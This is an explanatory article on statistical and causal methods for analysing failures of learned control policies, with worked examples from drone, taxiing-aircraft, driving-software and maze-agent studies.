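Once analysts have enough failures, they compare the failed runs with the successful ones. (Altering one failed run until it succeeds is a separate technique, which explains a single failure.) An example with invented numbers shows how the main methods work. Suppose a drone makes 100 runs in each of four combinations of wind and fog, with these failures:

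| | Clear | Foggy |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 2 | 3 |
| Windy | 3 | 32 |

The usual first step is to plot the failure rate against each condition in turn, but this can hide an interaction, where the effect of one condition depends on another. Windy runs failed 35 times in 200 (17.5%) and calm runs 5 times in 200 (2.5%), a sevenfold difference. The figures for fog are identical. Both plots are accurate, but they would mislead an operator deciding about a windy, clear day, because wind raised the failure rate only from 2% to 3% in clear air. In fog, wind raised it from 3% to 32%. Plotting wind and fog together would reveal this interaction.

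With more conditions, analysts often turn to logistic regression, which fits a formula for the odds of failure, p/(1 − p), where p is the failure rate:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁W + b₂F + b₃WF

Here W is 1 in wind and 0 in calm air, and F is 1 in fog and 0 in clear air. For the invented runs, b₁ and b₂ are both about 0.42, so wind alone or fog alone multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.5. The coefficient of the last term, the interaction, is b₃. It is about 2.31, so when wind and fog are both present, the odds are about ten times what their separate effects would imply.

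An analyst has to decide to include that term. Without it, the best-fitting formula gives failure rates of about 0.5% in calm, clear air, 4.5% with wind or fog alone and 30.5% with both. The rate for both is close to the recorded one, but the formula makes wind in clear air look nine times as dangerous as calm, clear air, when the recorded rates were 3% with wind and 2% without.

Even with 400 runs, the size of the interaction is uncertain. The factor of ten has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1 to 89, which is wide because the factor depends on three combinations with only two or three failures each. The difference in percentage points is estimated much more precisely. Wind added 1 percentage point to the failure rate in clear air and 29 in fog, a difference of 28 points with a confidence interval of about 17 to 39.

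A decision tree can find interactions between conditions without a special term for them. The algorithm splits the runs by the condition that best separates failures from successes, then splits each group again. In the example, wind and fog tie for the first split, so the tree would split by one and then the other, which isolates the windy, foggy runs. But many trees label each group with its most common outcome, which is success in all four groups. Such a tree would predict success everywhere and be right 90% of the time, but its predictions would be useless for safety, so analysts need each group's failure rate as well as its label.

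Rule learning produces statements such as "if windy and foggy, then fail". Precision and recall measure how good such a rule is. Precision is the failure rate among the runs the rule covers, here 32%. Recall is the share of all failures that the rule covers, here 32 of 40, or 80%.

Subgroup discovery looks for groups of runs with an unusual failure rate, without having to predict the outcome of every run. *Accelerating System-Level Debug Using Rule Learning and Subgroup Discovery Techniques* (Khasidashvili, 2022) applies it to the test logs of computer processors, and the same measures apply to flights. One measure, lift, is the group's failure rate divided by the overall rate. It is 3.2 for the windy, foggy runs and 1.75 for all windy runs. Lift alone favours tiny groups, since two runs that happened to fail in the rain would have a lift of 10. Weighted relative accuracy corrects for this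 by subtracting the overall failure rate from the group's rate and multiplying the difference by the group's share of all runs. The windy, foggy runs score 0.25 × (0.32 − 0.10) = 0.055, and the two rainy ones only about 0.0045.

Clustering sorts the failures into types, which helps when there are several different weaknesses. In *Dynasto* (2026), Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues tested two simulated highway-driving controllers. They translated each collision into a sequence of events, such as a car cutting in and then braking, linked the most similar sequences, and looked for tightly linked groups. About 200 failures per controller fell into about 12 patterns, few enough for a person to examine. Warner and colleagues grouped the error sequences that had caused truck collisions into three types, and a typical sequence from each type caused collisions again in every scenario they tried.

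The failures in a cluster may share a condition that is also common in successful runs, so analysts still have to compare each pattern with those runs. For example, if 90% of the failures in a cluster happened in daylight, but so did 90% of all runs, the pattern is not evidence that daylight makes those failures more likely.

### Rules from few runs, and spurious failures

Rule learning needs many labelled runs, which is a problem when each run is slow. In *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023) replace some runs with predictions. They used 16 test problems, of which fifteen were safety or performance requirements on aircraft-control and similar models, and one concerned a system that divides internet traffic among applications. None involved a neural policy, but the method uses only inputs and outcomes.

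Each run gets a score that is positive if the system passes and negative if it fails, and a clearer outcome puts the score further from zero. After an initial set of real runs, the researchers train several kinds of prediction model, called surrogates, and use whichever currently has the smallest average error. If the surrogate predicts a score of 8 with an average error of 2, the likely range of 6 to 10 is entirely positive, so they label the input a pass without running the system. If it predicts −1, the range of −3 to 1 includes both outcomes, so they run the system and retrain the surrogates on the result. Some labels are wrong because a prediction can be off by more than the average error. On the 12 problems where checking every label took little compute, about 1.4% of labels were wrong. A standard algorithm then turns the labelled inputs into if–then rules.

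On average, the rules correctly predicted the outcome for 83% of separate, randomly chosen inputs, with a precision of 72% and a recall of 88%. Rules learned from random runs, with the same time budget, had a precision of 57% and a recall of 83%. Two other methods, which concentrated real runs near the border between passing and failing, came in between. So the surrogates helped mainly by reducing false alarms, though more than a quarter of the inputs that the rules marked as failures still passed.

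Many of the rules described what Jodat and colleagues call spurious failures, which occur when a test breaks an assumption about how people will use the system and so don't point to a fault in it. For example, one requirement was for an autopilot to bring an aircraft to the chosen altitude within 500 seconds. A rule predicted failure if the throttle was almost closed and the pitch control pointed the nose down for the first 300 seconds. According to the aircraft's handbook, it cannot climb in that state, so no autopilot could have met the requirement.

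The researchers selected rules whose conditions had led to failure in every recorded case, and checked them against outside knowledge. A network engineer confirmed that all seven rules for the traffic system described overload. One of them set a joint limit on three classes of traffic, which the engineer said he could not have worked out from experience and existing tests. For the autopilot, the researchers used the handbook to confirm that 47 of 56 rules described spurious failures. The other nine could describe real faults or more spurious failures.

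Whether a failure is spurious depends on what the system is supposed to handle. A drone's crash in a hurricane does not reveal a weakness if nobody will fly it in one, but its operators still need to know how much wind it can withstand. If they expect it to fly in strong wind, a bad result there counts against the policy unless no policy could have done better. Lin and colleagues therefore verified that the hardest starting states in their tests were solvable. Humeniuk and colleagues counted a collision only if the other car began its manoeuvre far enough away for the tested car to react.

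### How a search distorts the failure rate

Suppose a search for failures directs 700 of 1,000 runs of the invented drone to windy, foggy conditions and 100 to each of the other three combinations. At the same failure rates as before, 224 of the 700 runs fail, and so do 8 of the other 300. The raw failure rate is 23.2%, but it would be 10% if the four combinations were equally common.

The search also distorts the comparison between conditions. In the records, 87.5% of the windy runs are now foggy, compared with 50% of the calm ones, so wind and fog are correlated there even if they are unrelated in the weather. Windy runs fail 28.4% of the time and calm runs 2.5%, so wind now appears to raise the failure rate elevenfold instead of sevenfold, although neither the policy nor the weather has changed.

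To correct for this, analysts weight each run by

w = (share of its conditions in service) / (share of its conditions in the test runs)

If the four combinations are equally common in service, each windy, foggy run has a weight of 0.25/0.70, or about 0.36, and every other run has a weight of 0.25/0.10 = 2.5. The weighted failure rate is

(8 × 2.5 + 224 × 0.357) / 1,000 = (20 + 80) / 1,000 = 10%

The same weights remove the artificial correlation between wind and fog. This technique, importance sampling, lets analysts estimate the real failure rate from a search. Uesato and colleagues sampled each starting condition with a probability proportional to its frequency times the square root of its predicted risk, which gives the most precise estimate if the predictions are right. For the standing figure, 15,000 runs were enough to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence,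 while random testing needed 510,000.

To reweight the results, analysts need to know how common each condition is in service. If wind and fog rarely occur together, the true rate may be far below 10%. For example, it would be 3.85% if 60% of flights were in calm, clear air, 25% in wind alone, 10% in fog alone and 5% in both. Analysts also need to know how likely the search was to choose each condition, which is hard to work out when the search keeps changing as it learns.

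Weights also cannot make up for conditions that the search rarely or never tried. If a quarter of all flights took place in calm, clear air but only one of 1,000 runs did, that run would have a weight of 250, and a failure in it would add 25 percentage points to the estimate. If there were no such run, the records would contain no information about those flights.

### False findings and missing conditions

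Analysts who test many conditions will find some that correlate with failure by chance. Suppose they test 20 conditions, all unrelated to failure, each at the usual 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The 20 conditions also form 190 pairs, and testing every pair for an interaction would produce nine or ten false findings on average. Tree and rule algorithms try even more combinations because they also choose the thresholds.

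Plots carry the same risk. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the starting position of the simulated humanoid had 47 variables. To plot the failures in two dimensions, the researchers compared all 1,081 pairs of variables and chose the pair that put the failures closest together. They used the plot to show how the reward varies with the starting position, which is harmless. But even randomly scattered failures would look clustered in the tightest of 1,081 plots, so the plot alone would be poor evidence that those two variables matter.

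One remedy is a stricter threshold. Testing each of the 20 conditions at 0.25% instead of 5% keeps the chance of any false finding just below 5%, but it also makes real effects easier to miss. A better remedy, when more runs are easy to make, is to use the first set only to suggest rules. The analysts write down one rule, such as "wind and fog together raise the failure rate above 20%", and then test it on fresh runs. A single test on new data has only a 5% chance of a false positive, however many rules the analysts considered before. Fresh runs also give a fairer estimate of the size of the effect, because chance usually exaggerates the most striking result in a large set of comparisons.

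Neither remedy helps with a condition that nobody recorded. If the log of the invented drone left out fog, it would show a failure rate of 17.5% in wind and 2.5% in calm air. Fresh runs with the same mix of weather would show the same difference, and nobody could tell from the log that wind is almost harmless on a clear day. A search also misses failures that depend on something it cannot vary. The truck search changed only the perceived position of the other car, so it could not have found a collision caused by an error in the car's perceived speed, however many runs it used.

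## When does a correlation show that the condition causes the failure?

A condition may correlate with failure because it causes the failure, or because a third factor, called a confounder, influences both. Fresh runs can confirm that the correlation was not a fluke, but they don't show which explanation is right, because a correlation produced by a confounder will also recur in every new set of runs with the same mix of conditions.

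*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze et al., 2025) works through an example with invented probabilities. A car's camera system misses more objects in rain than in sunshine, and still more in snow. The weather also affects the light, which is bright 55% of the time in sunshine but only 10% of the time in snow. Grouping the records by light level gives miss rates of 8.2% in low light, 5.3% in medium light and 4.8% in bright light. These differences alone don't show that brightening the camera's pictures before they reach the detector would help, because the weather may also affect detection in ways that don't involve light.

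But within each kind of weather, the system does best in medium light. Gansch and colleagues calculate that brightening the pictures would raise the overall share of missed objects from 5.5% to 5.66%, while shifting them towards medium brightness would lower it to 5.39%. An engineer who trusted the correlation and brightened the pictures would therefore have made the system slightly less safe.

### Observing a condition and setting it

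The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference in causal inference. P(miss | bright) is the share of objects that the system misses when the light happens to be bright. P(miss | do(bright)) is the share it would miss if somebody made the light bright every time, whatever the weather. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* explains, observing a variable's value gives information about its causes and about other effects of those causes, so bright light is evidence of sunshine. Setting the light by hand overrides its usual causes, so its brightness is no longer evidence about the weather.

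With w for the weather, the two probabilities are

P(miss | bright) = Σ P(miss | bright, w) × P(w | bright)

P(miss | do(bright)) = Σ P(miss | bright, w) × P(w)

where Σ adds up the terms for sun, rain and snow. The formula for do(bright) is the adjustment formula. Everything on its right-hand side is in the records, so an engineer can predict the result of an intervention without carrying one out.

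The formulas differ only in how much each kind of weather counts. The sun shines 60% of the time, but it accounts for 82.5% of the records with bright light. In bright light the system misses 4% of objects in sun, 8% in rain and 10.5% in snow, so the results are

observed: 0.825 × 4% + 0.15 × 8% + 0.025 × 10.5% = 4.76%

set: 0.6 × 4% + 0.3 × 8% + 0.1 × 10.5% = 5.85%

The same calculation for the other light levels gives:

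| Light | Objects missed when the light is observed | Objects missed when the light is set |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.20% | 5.75% |
| Medium | 5.27% | 5.10% |
| Bright | 4.76% | 5.85% |

Low light looks dangerous in the records mainly because 40% of those records come from snow, which falls only 10% of the time. With the same weather at every light level, bright light is the worst of the three by a narrow margin. (The weights that correct the results of a failure search for its unusual mix of conditions do much the same job.)

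### What the adjustment takes for granted

Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, lists three assumptions behind such calculations: consistency, positivity and no unmeasured confounding.

Consistency requires the condition in the records to be the same as the condition that somebody would set. The camera example leaves out the difference between brightening a picture with software and putting more light on the object. A dark picture contains less detail, and brightening does not restore it.

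Positivity requires every group to include records at each level of the condition. If snow had never coincided with bright light, analysts could not calculate a miss rate for that combination from the records, and the formula would be missing a value. They can check the data for such missing combinations.

Engineers cannot check for unmeasured confounding in the same way, because nobody collected the data that would reveal it. Without a record of the weather, the engineer could not have adjusted for it, and brighter pictures would have looked safer in the records. In *Multiple Causal Inference with Bayesian Factor Models*, Wang (2020) calls it "famously untestable" whether an analyst has observed all the confounders.

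Adjusting for every variable in the log can also mislead. Wind may make a drone crash partly by tilting it. An analyst who compares windy and calm flights with the same tilt removes that part of the effect, and may conclude that wind is harmless. Other adjustments create correlations. Suppose wind and a weak battery are unrelated, and each forces an emergency landing, but nothing else does. Among flights that ended in an emergency landing, every flight with a strong battery must have been windy, so the two conditions are correlated within that group.

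The back-door criterion is a rule for choosing which factors to adjust for, given a graph of which variables influence which. The chosen factors must not include anything that the condition affects. They must also block every path between the condition and the failure that begins with an arrow pointing into the condition, such as the path from light back to weather and on to the missed object. The rule doesn't supply the graph, and if the graph is wrong, the choice of factors may be wrong too.

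What analysts can do about a hidden confounder is ask how strong it would have to be. PyWhy's *Simulation-based sensitivity analysis* describes a software tool that adds a simulated confounder of a chosen strength and recalculates the effect. If the effect keeps its direction even at the greatest strength that experts find plausible, the conclusion is reasonably safe from that kind of confounder. For a ratio of failure rates, RR, there is a shortcut called the E-value:

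E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

If windy flights fail twice as often as calm ones, the E-value is about 3.4. A hidden factor could explain the whole difference if it made failure 3.4 times as likely and were 3.4 times as common on windy flights. Both figures seem plausible for rain if the aircraft uses a laser rangefinder.

### What a simulator settles

Testers who control the conditions can avoid most of these problems. If a simulator draws the light and the weather independently for each run, the mix of weather is the same at every light level, apart from chance. P(w | bright) then equals P(w), so the two formulas agree and the observed failure rate is also the failure rate under intervention. This works even for factors that nobody thought of, because nothing else in the run can influence a random draw. *Information Theoretic Causal Effect Quantification* compares such interventions to a medical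 trial that assigns patients to treatment at random. A full grid of settings has the same advantage, since every light level occurs equally often with every kind of weather.

However, the result shows only how the policy behaves in simulation. If the simulator's fog dims the camera image but does not affect the laser rangefinder, the tests will probably understate the effect of fog on a real drone. More runs will make the estimate more precise but will not correct this error.

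The size of an effect also depends on the other conditions. For the invented drone, wind adds 1 percentage point to the failure rate in clear air and 29 points in fog. If half of all flights are foggy, wind adds 15 points on average. If only 5% are, it adds 2.4 points. Both figures are correct causal effects, but for different climates. Similarly, if every run takes place at noon, the tests measure the effect of wind at noon and provide no evidence about its effect at dusk.

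A setting may also change several things at once. Time of day, for example, alters both shadows and brightness, which mattered for a network that steered an aircraft on the ground. An experiment that varies the setting can show that it makes a difference without showing which of these changes is responsible.

Analysts can bring confounding back into a sound experiment. *Methods in causal inference. Part 4* gives eight examples of this from randomised trials. Bulbulia's earlier article warns against excluding participants after the trial has begun. The equivalent for a drone would be to discard runs in which it never reached the tree. If strong wind blows the drone off course unless it starts in a steady position, the remaining windy runs will mostly be those with a steady start, and wind will look less dangerous than it is.

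### Experiments on agents in small mazes

Déletang and colleagues at DeepMind gave an early full account of how to run such experiments on trained agents. An analyst watches the agent, chooses a few variables and writes down competing hypotheses about what causes what. The analyst then looks for a manipulation for which the hypotheses predict different behaviour. The researchers tried this on six questions, each in a small grid world, and argued that observation alone could not answer any of them.

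One of the six was the maze with grass and sand floors. Moving the reward without changing the floor cut one agent's success rate from 99.6% to 53.6% and left the other's at 99.6%. Setting the floor type controlled where the first agent went.

The adjustment formula could not have replaced this experiment. To adjust for the floor, an analyst would need to know what each agent does when the floor points one way and the reward is the other way. Positivity fails completely here because floor and reward always matched in the observed runs, and more runs of the same kind would not have supplied any cases where they differed.

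Another experiment tested how agents remember which way to turn. At the start, an agent sees a tile of grass or sand that indicates the correct direction. Two agents solved this task almost perfectly. One kept the information in its internal memory. The other immediately moved to one side of the room and used its position as the memory. A few steps into the run, the researchers pushed the agents to the opposite side. The agent with the internal memory still turned the right way with a probability of 0.996. For the agent that relied on its position, the probability fell to 0.107 with one tile and 0.004 with the other, so it was following its new position to the wrong end rather than guessing. An analyst who had only watched the successful runs might well have concluded that both agents used the same kind of memory.

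Sometimes an analyst doesn't know which variable is the cause. In an example from Déletang and colleagues, a blue and a red agent in a corridor step left or right at the same moment. One chooses at random and the other usually copies it, so they tend to move in the same direction. This pattern is equally likely whichever agent leads. The researchers started with a probability of 0.5 that blue leads, and observing the moves didn't change it.

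They then forced red to step left. If blue leads, this doesn't affect blue, which goes right half the time. If red leads, the published results imply that blue would copy the step about 89% of the time. So the probability that blue leads rises to 0.823 when blue goes right and falls to 0.361 when it goes left. One forced step isn't enough to tell which one leads, but if blue copied ten in a row, the probability that blue leads would be only about 0.3%.

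This calculation assumes that either red or blue leads, and an intervention can only distinguish between hypotheses that someone has thought of. If both agents were following a hidden signal, pushing red would not affect blue, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that blue leads. Pushing blue as well would reveal the mistake, because red would not follow either.

In the last experiment, the researchers traced a chain of causes. An agent must reach a reward behind a door, and if the door is closed, the agent needs a key that is in the room. Agent A trained with both open and closed doors, while agent B trained only with closed ones. The table shows what the researchers observed and what happened when they intervened.

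| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success in runs where the agent took the key | 97.4% | 99.3% |
| Success in runs where it left the key | 98.9% | 44.5% |
| Success when the researchers made it take the key | 97.9% | 99.3% |
| Success when they kept it from taking the key | 49.7% | 33.4% |
| Runs in which it took the key after they closed the door | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Runs in which it took the key after they opened the door | 51.3% | 99.6% |

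Agent A leaves the key only when it doesn't need it, so in the observed runs it succeeds about equally often with and without the key, and the key appears useless. When the researchers withheld the key at random, agent A's success rate fell to about half, roughly the share of rooms where the door was open. Agent B succeeded less often than that, so it must have failed in some rooms with an open door, perhaps because it had never learned to go for the reward without the key.

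The experiment also showed that Agent A took the key in about half of the runs with an open door, although watching it had suggested that it took the key only when the door was closed.

To measure how much the door matters by way of the key, the researchers chained the two links together:

f(door) = Σ P(success | do(key)) × P(key | do(door))

where Σ adds the cases with and without the key. For agent A, f is 0.978 for a closed door and 0.744 for an open one. The difference of 0.234 is the effect of the door that runs through the key. For agent B it is 0.001, because B takes the key either way. The value of 0.744 is easy to misread as the success rate with an open door, which was actually 99.5%. It is the rate that would result if agent A treated the key as it does when the door is open, while the door was in fact closed in about half the rooms.

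The same chaining would work for the delivery drone. The first link would come from measuring how far the wind tilts the drone, and the second from flying it in still air with a badly balanced parcel.

These worlds are tiny, and the researchers could easily see that the floor was a likely confounder. They acknowledge that finding the right hypotheses and experiments takes ingenuity and a lot of work, and that they don't know how to automate it. They also give no confidence intervals, which matters little for a fall from 0.996 to 0.004 but would matter a lot for a rare failure.

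### Causal graphs that experts draw

A driving system has too many variables for researchers to design an experiment by hand for every pair, so some put their assumptions into a causal graph. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly influences the second. The arrows must not form a loop. If every node also has a table of its probabilities for each combination of its direct causes' values, the result is a causal Bayesian network. To calculate the effect of setting a variable, the analyst deletes the arrows that point into it, fixes its value and recalculates the probabilities of the other variables.

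Gansch and colleagues prefer to have experts draw the arrows of the causal graph and to estimate the probabilities from data, because people are poor at judging probabilities. Their main example is a driving system with two sensors that rarely misses an object unless both sensors miss it. The first sensor has trouble with small or hidden objects, and the second with distant objects and heavy traffic. Heavy traffic also hides more objects from the first sensor, so it confounds the effect of hidden objects.

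They use two ratios to rank the conditions by how much engineers could gain from removing them:

correlational: P(miss) / P(miss | nothing hidden)

causal: P(miss) / P(miss | do(nothing hidden))

The correlational ratio is 2.49 and the causal ratio is 1.97. An engineer who used the correlational ratio would expect to cut missed objects by about 60%, but would cut them by only about 49% because the heavy traffic would remain. A fault tree, the traditional diagram of how basic faults combine into a failure, cannot represent this difference because it treats the basic faults as independent.

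The network can also separate the ways a condition causes failures, as the key-and-door experiment did. Heavy traffic makes a missed object 9.6 times as likely as light traffic does. The factor would be 1.2 if traffic acted only by hiding objects from the first sensor, and 8.1 if it acted only on the second sensor. Under these assumptions, engineers should work on the second sensor.

But the arrows and numbers in the graph are invented. Gansch and colleagues compare the network with a fault tree for the same imaginary system, and leave validation with real data to future work. Their calculations show what follows from a graph and that the choice of method matters, but not that this graph describes any real system.

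*CRRL* (2026), a framework for helping autonomous vehicles recover from failures, takes its probabilities from driving logs. Experts again supplied the arrows, here for encounters between two vehicles, and the software sorted speed, acceleration, throttle and steering into a few categories each. Estimating probabilities from logs is better than inventing them, but it doesn't test the arrows. An algorithm can fill in the probability tables for any graph, including one in which missed objects cause darkness. If light and missed objects were the only variables, that backwards graph would fit the records exactly as well as the correct one.

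### Causal graphs learned from test runs

Causal discovery algorithms try to infer from data which variables cause which. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses one to search for failures of Apollo, Baidu's driving software. Apollo is made of separate modules rather than a single neural policy, but the method needs only records of Apollo's surroundings, its actions and any collisions.

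At each moment of a simulated drive, they divide the area around the car into 32 cells and record whether each contains another vehicle. Five more variables record whether the car is speeding up, slowing down, turning left, turning right or holding steady. Two others record a collision, one for those the car caused and one for those another vehicle caused. All 39 variables are either 0 or 1. For each drive, an algorithm called LiNGAM then looks for a graph in which every variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus random noise:

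xᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼxⱼ + eᵢ

The noise in the data can show which of two variables causes the other, which correlation alone cannot. If x causes y and the noise is not normally distributed, the errors from predicting y from x are independent of x, but the errors from predicting x from y depend on y. The algorithm uses this difference to decide which variable is the cause.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this method identifies the correct graph when the variables are continuous, the relations are linear, and the noise terms are independent of one another, with at most one of them normally distributed. Tang and colleagues' variables are only ever 0 or 1, so the guarantee doesn't cover their data. Without further assumptions, data on discrete variables can only narrow the graph down to a group of graphs that imply the same independences. A chain from wind to tilt to crash is in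 the same group as the reverse chain, so the data can't distinguish them.

Assuming independent noise also means assuming there is no hidden common cause, but the speed of the other vehicles could easily be one. The cells record where those vehicles are but not how fast they are moving. A vehicle that approaches quickly may make the car brake and may also hit it. Since its speed is not in the graph, the algorithm could draw an arrow from braking to collision even if braking made collisions less likely.

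Tang and colleagues checked 200 of these graphs, each against data from the same drive. One check was a permutation test that Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023) developed in *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*. A causal graph implies that certain variables are independent once we know the values of certain others. The test counts how many of these independences the data violate, then shuffles the variable names on the graph many times, counting again after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffled graphs with no more violations than the original.

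The average p-value was 0.001, so the learned graphs fit far better than shuffled ones. Eulig and colleagues call beating shuffled graphs "a surprisingly high bar", which experts' graphs and learned graphs often fail to clear. But they present the test as a way to falsify a graph, not prove it. A graph can fit better than nearly all its shuffled versions and still have some arrows wrong, and a graph learned from the data has an advantage when tested on the same data. The test also assumes independent observations, but successive moments of one drive closely resemble each other.

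Other checks tested how stable the estimated effects were. One removed a random part of the data, and another added a "random common cause". In the source code of DoWhy, the software library they used, this added variable is random noise unrelated to the supposed cause or its effect. Adding it should barely change an estimate, whether or not the estimate is confounded, so this check doesn't test for hidden confounders, despite its name.

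The graphs were still useful for finding failures. The search changes the routes of other vehicles, mostly those with the largest estimated effect. In a 10-hour run it found 98.4 violations on average, compared with 42.4 for the best existing method and 52.6 when the researchers replaced the guided changes with random ones. But a rough guide to which vehicles matter can help a search even if the guide confuses causes with correlations. The researchers did not compare their search with one that used ordinary correlations, so it is unclear whether the causal part helped.

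Tang and colleagues describe a drive in which another vehicle hit the car. The learned graph has arrows to the collision from a vehicle at the car's front right, a vehicle at its rear right and the car's own acceleration. They interpret this as the car trying to escape from between the two vehicles and failing because the one behind behaved badly. They may be right, but a more direct test would be to repeat the drive in the simulator without the rear vehicle, or without the acceleration, and see whether the collision still happens. A hidden common cause could not mislead this test as it can the algorithm, but they report no such reruns.

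## Does the policy respond to the condition that was recorded?

Rerunning a flight without wind, or a drive without one of the other vehicles, shows whether that condition made a difference, but not what the policy responded to. A policy receives only sensor readings, not a logged condition such as "two in the afternoon", and that condition may change the readings in several ways at once or hardly at all.

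Analysts therefore have to watch for proxy conditions, which correlate with failure only because they accompany the condition the policy responds to. When one occurs without the other, such as wind without rain, a safety rule based on the proxy will forbid some harmless runs and permit some dangerous ones.

### An aircraft that strayed in the afternoon

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that steers a taxiing aircraft along a runway. A neural network takes each image from a forward-facing camera on the right wing and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A hand-written controller turns these estimates into a steering angle.

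Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested it in a flight simulator. Boeing did not at first tell the university researchers which pictures it had used for training, so they could not aim their tests at known gaps. They varied six parameters: how far along the runway the aircraft started, how far to the side, its heading, the type of cloud, the amount of rain, and the time of day between 6 am and 6 pm. (They had also tried a tyre mark on the runway, but dropped it because its effect was negligible.)

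Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Since many runs started up to 8 metres away, the researchers gave the aircraft 10 seconds to come within 1.5 metres, and it then had to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. TaxiNet met this requirement in only 55.2% of more than 4,000 random runs, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1% of them.

The researchers scored each run by how clearly it had passed or failed, and plotted the scores against each parameter. TaxiNet failed consistently in the early morning but did well in the late morning. The effect of clouds depended on the hour. At 8 am, TaxiNet did much worse under dark stratus cloud than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did worse under a clear sky. It performed similarly along the whole runway except between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres, where it veered off completely.

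The airport map explained the last pattern. Another runway crosses at about 1,450 metres, and the simulator's pictures showed that the crossing obscures the centreline and edge markings. Distance along the runway was therefore a proxy for obscured markings. A warning about the 1,450-metre point would be useful only at this airport, whereas a warning about obscured markings could apply anywhere.

Fremont and colleagues attributed the early-morning failures to dim light. The afternoon failures were harder to explain, because the picture at 2 pm under a clear sky is bright, and TaxiNet did very well at noon, when it is brightest. When they compared pictures from different hours, they noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the frame shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Clouds make the shadow much fainter, which would explain why TaxiNet did worse under a clear sky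 at 2 pm.

To test this idea, they fixed the aircraft's starting position, cleared the sky and varied only the time of day, once with the simulator's shadow rendering on and once with it off. The scores fluctuated strongly through the afternoon with shadows, but the fluctuations disappeared without them, even though the height of the sun still changed from run to run. Time of day caused failures in the simulator because changing the hour moved the shadow, but it was only a proxy for what the network responded to.

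Where the shadow falls in the picture depends on the direction of the sun relative to the aircraft. An aircraft taxiing the other way, or in another season, would have its shadow in a different place at 2 pm, so an operating rule that bans afternoon taxiing could cover the wrong hours.

Switching off shadow rendering removes every shadow, so the test can't confirm that the aircraft's own shadow was the cause, though it is by far the most likely one. The test also doesn't show how the shadow affected the network's output. The network may have treated the shadow's edge as a line on the runway, or the shadow may have hidden the real line.

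### Locating and repairing the fault

Fremont and colleagues also checked which part of TaxiNet caused the failures. They repeated the failed runs with the aircraft's true position and heading in place of the network's estimates, and the aircraft met the requirement every time. The hand-written controller could therefore handle all of these situations when given correct inputs, and the network's errors caused the failures. They could run this check because TaxiNet, unlike the delivery drone's policy, clearly separates perception from steering.

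The researchers then retrained the network in two rounds.

| Training pictures | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| First round: random mix of all conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| First round: evenly spread mix of all conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Second round: more from the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Both versions from the first round used as many pictures as the original but drew them from the full range of test conditions. This removed the dependence on time of day and clouds, but the runway intersection remained a problem. The new pictures differed from the old ones in many ways at once, so this was not a second test of the shadow hypothesis.

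In the second round, half of the training pictures came from the stretch between 1,200 and 1,600 metres, up from a fifth. The aircraft then rarely left the runway at the intersection, but it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline. It also did worse on the rest of the runway than it had with the versions from the first round.

In another attempt, the researchers took the first retrained network, which had met the requirement in 82% of runs, and trained it further with 20% more pictures. The figure rose to 85% when the extra pictures came from the general mix, but fell to 73% when they all showed the intersection. So even after correctly identifying the dangerous condition, the researchers still had to work out how to fix it. They consider a 14% failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system, and stress that TaxiNet was a simple prototype that nobody intended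 to deploy.

The shadow finding also may not apply to other networks. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) examined a version of TaxiNet on other runways and counted only departures from the runway as failures. The aircraft's shadow was visible in the evening images but made no significant difference.

Time of day still mattered, but its effect depended on the starting position. From some positions the aircraft left the runway in the morning but stayed on it at night. In one such case, Chakraborty and colleagues found that the network confused a marking at the side of the runway with the centreline by day, but the marking was too dark to see at night. From other positions the night was more dangerous because the network could no longer pick out the centreline. If an analyst recorded only the time of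 day, these opposite effects could cancel out in the average. The researchers based their explanation of the daytime failure on the pictures and the aircraft's path. Removing the side marking from the daytime scene would test it, just as switching off shadows tested the earlier explanation.

### A robot arm in a dark room

In a simulator, a change in lighting directly changes the picture the policy receives, but in the real world the picture comes from a camera, and most cameras adjust automatically to the light.

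In *Camera equalisation of an 11.5× drop in environmental illuminance*, Cowling (2026) tested four policies on a low-cost robot arm with two cameras, one fixed in front of the arm and one on its wrist. The arm had to put a green ball in a basket within 30 seconds and ignore two red balls. All four policies had learned from the same 50 demonstrations, which an operator had recorded at about 500 lux, a typical level for a well-lit office. Cowling ran each policy from ten fixed ball positions at about 520 lux, and again the next day at about 45 lux.

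| Policy | Successes at about 520 lux | Successes at about 45 lux |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| SmolVLA | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Diffusion Policy | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| π0.5 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| All four | 20 of 40 | 19 of 40 |

The overall change in success rate was −2.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −23 to +19. Cowling puts the probability of an average drop of at least 20 points at 2.4%, but that of a drop of at least 10 points at 19%. The results for single policies are much less informative because, with ten runs at each light level, a fall in the true success rate from 70% to 40% would be statistically significant only about 12% of the time.

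The recorded video shows that these policies never had to cope with dim light, so we can't conclude that they would cope well with it. The light at the cameras fell by about 90%, but average image brightness fell by only 3% on the front camera and 19% on the wrist camera. Pixel values are not proportional to light, and after conversion these figures correspond to about 7% and 38% less light in the pictures.

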